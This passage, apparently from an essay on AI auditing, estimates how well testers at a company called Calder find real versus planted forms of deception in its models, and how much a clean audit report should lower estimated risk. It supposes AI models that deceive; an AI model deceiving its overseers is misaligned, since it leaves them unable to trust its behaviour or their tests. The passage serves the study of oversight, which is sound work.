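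Over several years, incidents and whistleblower reports could also show whether real flaws are as easy to find as planted ones. Suppose ten real forms of deception are now known in Calder's models, and its testers found three of them before anyone else. Their success rate on known real flaws would be 30 per cent, compared with 60 per cent on planted ones, and a clean report would lower a 20 per cent risk to 15 per cent instead of 9. The true success rate is probably lower still, because the ten exclude undiscovered flaws.
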